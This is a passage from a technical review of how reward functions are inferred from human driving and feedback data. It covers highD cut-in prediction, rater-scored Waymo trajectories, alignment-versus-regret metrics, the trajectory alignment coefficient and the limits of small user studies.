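### Predicting who will cut in

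*Game-Theoretic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Competitive Human Driving* (Song, 2026) used highD, a set of drone recordings from German motorways, to predict whether a driver would cut into a tight gap within three seconds. It used 586,031 samples for training and 294,514 for testing. Features included safety, comfort, efficiency and, in some versions, how the situation had changed over the previous half second.

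The best models were right more than 75% of the time, but always predicting "stay" would have been right 78.5% of the time, because drivers stayed in their lane in that share of the samples. Precision, the share of predicted cut-ins that happened, is more informative. It reached at most 51.0%, compared with 4.4% for an older model with a hand-designed reward. The older model was a weak baseline, since random guessing would have a precision of about 21.5%, but the new models' best result was still more than twice that. The new models also found up to 49.0% of the real cut-ins.

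Song's goal was prediction, and some choices that help with prediction distort the reward. Cut-ins were the rarer outcome, so the training gave extra weight to predicting them correctly, which will tend to make drivers seem keener to cut in than they were. Three of the four models also assume that the value of cutting in does not depend on whether the other driver yields, so in those models the "game" between the two drivers has no effect on the prediction.

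### What the recording leaves out

Other drivers can change a person's behaviour without changing what that person wants. *The impact of the following vehicles' behaviors on the car-following behaviors* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared drivers in the highD dataset who had a car within one second behind them with drivers who had at least three seconds of space behind them. Across 81 pairs in which the cars in front had similar speeds over time, the tailgated drivers stayed an average of 2.48 seconds behind the car in front, and the others 3.67 seconds (p < 0.001).

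The researchers then fitted a separate reward to each group, using only the driver's speed, the gap to the car ahead and the difference in speed between the two cars. For tailgated drivers, the states with positive rewards were mostly those where they were closing the gap. A car that used this reward would try to close the gap even with nobody behind it.

Liu and colleagues conclude that pressure from behind makes people follow more closely. This is plausible, but the two groups contained different drivers, and dense traffic shortens the gaps both in front of a car and behind it. Matching the groups on the speed of the car in front may not remove that effect. If it doesn't, the fitted reward reflects traffic density rather than a reaction to the tailgater.

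Habit is just as hard to rule out. The highD cameras covered 420 metres of road, which a car at 30 metres per second crosses in 14 seconds. A driver who stays close to the car ahead for that long may like small gaps, follow closely out of habit, or be running late. Recording the same person on different roads and at different times would help separate these explanations. The taxi data included such recordings, but Ziebart and colleagues pooled the drivers' data. Even a correct account of what someone wants while driving may not describe the ride they want as a passenger.

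### Drivers who do not notice the ice

A driver may also pass close to a hazard because they haven't seen it. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, model a driver who plans as though only some of the objects on the road existed. The driver attends to a set of objects C with probability proportional to

exp(V(C) − |C| + Σ λₖnₖ(C)), summing over every type of object k

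V(C) is the reward the driver would actually earn by considering only the objects in C when planning. |C| is the number of objects in C, so each one counts as one point of effort. nₖ(C) is the number of objects of type k in C, and λₖ is the driver's bias towards noticing that type.

If λ for ice is −10, noticing a patch of ice subtracts 11 points in total. The driver will usually overlook a patch that is unlikely to do much harm, but notice one that could make the car hit a parked vehicle, since that collision subtracts 100 points. If λ is −100, the driver overlooks both. The program is given the reward and searches for the values of λ that make the observed driving most probable.

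Banerjee and colleagues tested this on 1,000 simulated agents, not people, generating 125 drives for each agent in a grid world. The program estimated the biases for ice and traffic cones well, but the bias for parked cars less accurately. The penalty for hitting a parked car was so large that agents usually attended to parked cars whatever their bias, so their driving revealed little about that bias.

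The researchers also fitted ordinary IRL to an agent that tended to overlook ice. They gave it the true reward and let it add a bonus for driving on ice, random errors and a different discount factor. The fitted driver was more erratic than the real agent and sometimes missed the goal. It also mostly used one of two icy patches that the agent had used about equally. In this case, treating inattention as a preference made both the reward and the predictions inaccurate. A reward with more parameters might have predicted better, but it would still have been wrong about the agent's preferences.

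A larger test used ten scenes from Waymo's recordings of real traffic. The surrounding cars followed their recorded paths, but the car under study was driven by a trained program that could see only one other vehicle at a time. The method reliably recovered the biases of 215 such programs, but it needed at least 80 drives from each, or about 12 minutes of driving. The Highway 101 recordings contain about one minute per person.

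The method also requires a known reward. Banerjee and colleagues leave it to future work to estimate the reward and the biases together and to test the method on human behaviour.

### Asking raters about the same scene

Researchers can also learn what counts as good driving by showing people a recorded scene and asking them to judge several things the car could do next. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) did this for *WOD-E2E*, a Waymo dataset of 4,021 rare and difficult situations, such as debris on the road or a cyclist losing control.

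A trained rater finds the moment when the car has to make a decision. A program proposes up to 64 paths for the next five seconds and narrows them down, usually to fewer than 12. The rater picks three, including at least one good one, and scores each out of 10. A path loses two points for each problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and one point for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. Raters can deduct more when several problems occur together.

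To score a new driving system, Waymo compares its planned path with the three rated ones after three and five seconds. At each time, a rated path with score s contributes

s × 0.1^max(d − 1, 0)

Here d is the larger of two ratios, one sideways and one lengthwise, each the distance between the two paths divided by the distance allowed. For a fast car, the distance allowed after five seconds is 1.8 metres sideways and 7.2 metres lengthwise. The system's score is the best of the three results at each time, averaged over the two times, with a minimum of 4.

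Suppose a plan is within the allowance of a path rated 10 at three seconds, but 2.16 metres to one side of it at five seconds. Then d is 1.2 at five seconds, the results for the two times are 10 and 6.3, and the score is about 8.2, provided no other rated path is closer. If d were 1.5 at both times, both results would be 3.2, and the score would be raised to the minimum of 4. A sensible plan that resembles none of the rated paths therefore scores 4, the same as a turn in the wrong direction or a plan that closely follows a path rated 1.

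The usual alternative is to measure the average distance between the plan and the path the car took. This penalises a system for passing debris on the left when the recorded car passed on the right, even if both were safe. Across 19 systems submitted to Waymo, Xu and colleagues found that performance on the two measures was only mildly correlated. For example, WayNet had one of the smallest distance errors but a much lower rater score than most, while HMVLM had one of the highest rater scores, at 7.736, despite a larger distance error than many systems.

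This shows that the two measures can rank driving systems differently. The raters were scoring paths that a program had generated, so we can't conclude that they disliked what the recorded drivers did. To test that directly, researchers could have them score the recorded path alongside the others. Some of the recordings came from self-driving cars, so staying close to the recorded path does not always mean driving like a person.

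Rater scores can also be used as a training reward. Poutine, which was trained on the rater score, achieved a rater score of 7.986, while AutoVLA, which was trained on distance, achieved 7.556. Xu and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the choice of reward, although the two systems also used different training data, and Poutine was trained on the same measure used to test it. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (October 2026) lists systems scoring 7.84 and 7.856 among the ten best published methods, so Poutine's 2025 result is still competitive.

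The raters avoid some of the problems of recorded driving, since they have time to look around the scene and no one is tailgating them. But they follow Waymo's list of faults, so their scores measure agreed standards of driving rather than what a particular passenger would enjoy. They also see what other road users did next in the recording, which the driver could not have known. Those road users do not react to the proposed path, so a lane change can look like a near miss even if another driver would have slowed down and made it safe.

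## Measuring success when the true reward is unknown

Researchers who write a scripted teacher know its reward and can check a learned reward against it. They don't know a real driver's reward, and Chan and colleagues warned that asking for it may introduce the biases under study. If researchers use the same wrong assumption to interpret what people report and what they do, the reported and inferred rewards can agree and both be wrong. Researchers who test with real people therefore need a substitute for the true reward.

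### Substitutes for the true reward

The most direct substitute for an unknown true reward is one that researchers assign to people. In the delivery game that Knox and colleagues used to compare models of preference, online workers learned that reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep lost $50, and each move cost $1, or $2 on brick. They practised on maps that taught one or two rules at a time, then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short routes. The learning program received only their answers. The researchers then planned routes using the learned reward and scored those routes using the assigned reward.

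This gives an exact score, but a high score may show only that people can follow instructions. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, researchers taught one group to prefer whichever route had earned more so far, and another to prefer the route with the higher possible final total. Both groups' answers moved towards the rule they had learned. When asked how often they agreed with their rule, the first group averaged 4.2 out of 7 and the second 6.3. Some people in the first group apparently gave answers they did not believe in.

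Calibration, as used in the lander and steering studies, requires an assigned reward only for the practice tasks. It assumes that people make the same errors when pursuing their own goals. The method can succeed even if this assumption is false, provided the test also has an assigned goal and resembles the practice tasks.

Researchers can also hold back some of a person's choices and test how well the program predicts them, which does not require knowing the true reward. Knox and colleagues scored their two models this way, although both models used the assigned reward and learned only its scale. The average loss was 0.57 for the regret model and 0.62 for the summed-reward model, compared with 0.69 for a coin toss. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 57% and 54% for the choices people made.

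A reward function can predict every choice a person makes and still be wrong. In an example adapted to driving from Knox and colleagues, a car can wait, which scores 0, or try to overtake, which is equally likely to save time or cause a scrape that loses 10 points. If the time saved is worth 11 points, overtaking scores 0.5 on average and the car should try it. If it is worth 9, overtaking scores −0.5 on average and the car should wait. In both cases, a person who judges clips by their outcomes and makes no mistakes will prefer a successful overtake to waiting, and waiting to a scrape. Both rewards therefore predict all of that person's choices, but they lead to opposite decisions.

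Something similar may have happened with the people taught to compare routes by their earnings so far. Training made their answers fit the summed-reward model better, but the rewards learned from those answers produced comparatively poor behaviour. This may be because very consistent answers show which outcomes people prefer but not how strongly they prefer them.

Predictions also need to be compared with a sensible baseline. In *MILE* (2025), ten people supervised a real robot and took control 30% to 40% of the time, so a program that always predicted "no intervention" would have been right 60% to 70% of the time. The researchers included that program in their comparison.

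Another option is to have users rate the trained robot, as in the DemPref study. This tests the behaviour people would get, but only in the scenes they watch, where a wrong reward may happen to produce the right movement. Ratings can also repeat a teacher's bias. A passenger who exaggerates a risk may give high marks to a car whose reward exaggerates it too.

Some questionnaires are unreliable too. *BlenDAgger* (2026), a study of people correcting a robot, reported how consistently participants answered related questions, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.7 is a common minimum. Consistency was at least 0.77 for three topics, but only 0.48 for whether the robot had helped them make corrections.

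Task time and interference do not depend on anyone's opinion, and in the cup-stacking study they were evidence that better predictions helped people. But they measure the whole system, not just the learned part. In *Learning to Plan in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026), 12 adults worked with a robot to find hidden objects and succeeded in 96% of trials. The robot responded wrongly to 46 of 469 inputs, and about seven of those errors came from the learned policy. Doubling the policy's errors would have lowered the robot's accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points.

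People also adapt to robots. They may finish sooner because they have learned to work around a robot's faults, or push it less because they have given up, as some did when correcting the Franka arm.

### Weight distance and regret

When researchers know the true weights, w\*, they usually compare them with the learned weights, ŵ, in one of two ways. The first is a distance between the weights, such as the mean squared difference or the alignment, which is the cosine of the angle between them:

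alignment = (ŵ · w\*) / (‖ŵ‖ ‖w\*‖)

An alignment of 1 means that the weights point in the same direction and so lead to the same best behaviour. The other measure is policy regret:

regret = w\* · φ(ξ\*) − w\* · φ(ξ̂)

Here ξ\* is the best trajectory under the true weights and ξ̂ is the best one under the learned weights.

Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, argue that neither measure reliably indicates how well a robot will behave. In their example, a robot moves to a goal at constant speed, and the user dislikes long paths and jerky ones equally. The table compares A and B, two estimates of the user's weights, in two scenes with different goals.

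| Weights on length and jerk | Alignment | Regret, first scene | Regret, second scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| True weights (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Estimate A (0.4, 0.6) | 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Estimate B (0.6, 0.4) | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0 |

The two estimates are equally close to the truth, but they produce different paths. In the first scene, B loses more than six times as much reward as A. A researcher who tested only in that scene would choose A, even though A does worse than B in the second.

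This happens because the best path does not change smoothly with the weights. When a robot plans a path around an obstacle, many different weights can give the same tight detour. Once the weight on path length is high enough, the robot switches to the other side of the obstacle.

Wilde and Alonso-Mora also prove that an alignment arbitrarily close to 1 puts no limit on the regret, and that good results in a training scene guarantee nothing about a test scene. The first result needs features that can differ without limit. Since ξ̂ is the best trajectory under ŵ,

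regret ≤ (w\* − ŵ) · [φ(ξ\*) − φ(ξ̂)]

If every trajectory's features lay between 0 and 1, using B's weights instead of the true ones would reduce the true reward by at most 0.2. But path length has no upper limit when the robot may have to work anywhere.

To see how common the problem is, Wilde and Alonso-Mora generated random weights for simulated users and treated other random weights as estimates of them. They then calculated two correlations, averaged over many users and scenes:

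| Task | Alignment with reward earned | Reward in one scene with reward in others |
|---|---|---|
| Navigating near people | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Driving | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Serving drinks with a robot arm | 0.45 | 0.80 |

The correlations varied widely, and some were negative. Many of the random estimates were probably less accurate than those a good learning method would produce, so the averages may not apply to accurate estimates. But in some navigation scenes, estimates with an alignment of about 0.95 led to less than a quarter of the best possible reward on a normalised scale. Wilde and Alonso-Mora suggest testing in several scenes, possibly chosen to expose weaknesses.

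### Agreement with a person's ranking

With real people, researchers can calculate neither alignment nor regret unless they assign the reward. They can, however, calculate the trajectory alignment coefficient, which the racing study adapted for training. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, define it as

(P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)]

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The result runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. Potential shaping does not affect it if the trajectories in each pair start under the same conditions.

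Suppose a reward gives 10 points for a safe drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A car that crashes on 10% of its drives earns 4 points on average, so the reward ranks it above a parked car, though most people would rank it below. These four options form six pairs, and people would agree with the reward on the other five, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

The coefficient counts all disagreements equally, however serious. In this example, the one reversed pair determines whether a dangerous car should drive at all. The reward favours driving until the crash rate reaches about 17%. Without the risky car in the ranking, the coefficient would have been a perfect 1.

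The trajectories therefore need to be varied, and there need to be enough of them. In a game on a 4-by-4 grid, rankings of 12 trajectories gave nearly the same information as rankings of 1,200. Racing seems to need more data. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* tested the coefficient on 400 comparisons and found that it reliably predicted people's later preferences only above a certain number of comparisons. The study's main experiments collected just ten comparisons per round, for at most four rounds, so the coefficient probably did little to help them.

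A person's ranking can also be mistaken, and a reward that reproduces the mistake will score well. The first user study avoided this problem by ranking trajectories with the grid game's own score instead of an expert's judgement. Eleven people with reinforcement learning experience chose between pairs of reward functions. They picked the one that trained better policies 93% of the time when they could see the coefficient and 65% when they could not. This shows that the coefficient helps when the ranking is right.

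### Who takes part

*Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muslimani and Taylor, 2024) includes the review that Kharyal and colleagues cite on how rarely researchers test with people. It covered 45 papers on learning from preferences, 22 of which tested their methods with people other than the authors. Only 41% of those 22 included non-experts, and none described its participants adequately. Of the 18 that reported how many people took part, eight had 15 or fewer, and the median was 19. These figures are approximate because the review found papers through web searches and citations, and left out work on language models and papers available only as preprints.

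The numbers are small partly because collecting human input takes time. In *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) considered human input impractical for a benchmark that has to evaluate methods quickly. In Muslimani and Taylor's own study, each person needed 60 to 90 minutes to train a simulated robot on one simple task.

Laboratories often recruit whoever is nearby. Twelve of Muslimani and Taylor's 16 participants worked or studied in AI. For *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), researchers recruited 48 people from their own institute's two sites in Germany. They excluded four who gave the robot no feedback, although a robot in ordinary use would encounter such people too. The *BlenDAgger* team instead removed the most experienced of its 15 recruits. But to save time, it used an expert's corrections to improve the robot during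 the study, so the results describe what correcting the robot was like, not how much the robot could learn from novices.

Many small studies have each person try every method. People differ greatly in skill, and comparing each person with themselves removes much of that variation. But people improve with practice, which favours the methods they try later. Varying the order balances this on average, unless practice with one method helps more than practice with another.

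Some studies measure the effect of practice directly. The hidden-object study compared each person's first three trials with the later ones. In *One Body, Two Minds* (2026), a study of a robotic hand, everyone completed three trials, and then four users, whose experience ranged from half an hour to more than 30 hours, competed for the fastest times.

Online studies can recruit more people, but some of them do not pay attention. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* removed 19 of 49 people from one experiment and 33 of 60 from another. The researchers set the minimum score on a comprehension test after seeing the distribution of scores. They also removed anyone who preferred a route that hit a sheep to one that did not. This filtering is a sensible check on attention, but it makes the remaining teachers look more reliable than the people who signed up. It also removes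 obvious mistakes, which do the most damage to a learned reward.

Filtering participants can also make groups less comparable. In the first experiment, the researchers removed nine of the 19 people in the untrained group but only one of the 11 who had learned to judge routes by their possible final total. They therefore compared about half of one group with nearly all of the other. In the second experiment, they used nine people per group because they could not find a tenth suitable person for one group before the pool of available workers might have changed.

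### What a small study can establish

Suppose each person tries an old and a new method, and researchers count how many do better with the new one. The table shows how many people must do better with it for the result to be significant at the usual 5% level, and how often a study would reach that number if the new method were better for 70% of all people.

| People in the study | Number who must do better | Chance of a significant result |
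|---|---|---|
| 5 | Even all 5 is not enough | 0% |
| 10 | 9 | 15% |
| 15 | 12 | 30% |
| 50 | 33 | 78% |

Tests that also use the size of each person's improvement can detect more than a count of how many people improved. Even so, a study of 5 to 15 people can usually detect only large effects that most participants share.

A non-significant result is weak evidence that two things are equal. Muslimani and Taylor found no significant differences between demographic groups and concluded that their method works regardless of background. But in one task, with 12 participants, the average learning score was 11,044 for people with degrees and 6,248 for those with only a high-school diploma. The study was too small to tell whether this difference was real.

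When each person uses only one method, a single participant can change the result. In the 2026 paper on racing styles, Muslimani and colleagues also asked 11 practitioners to set eight reward weights for Lunar Lander. Six saw the trajectory alignment coefficient as they worked, and policies trained on their rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time. Policies from the five who did not see it landed there 20% of the time (p = 0.042). The standard error for those five was also 20 percentage points, which is possible only if one person's reward worked almost every time and the other four almost never did. If a second person's reward had worked as well, the group's average would have doubled.

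Small studies are better at showing that something can happen than at showing how often it does. If a method repeatedly learns the wrong reward from one careful participant, that disproves a claim that it works for everyone.
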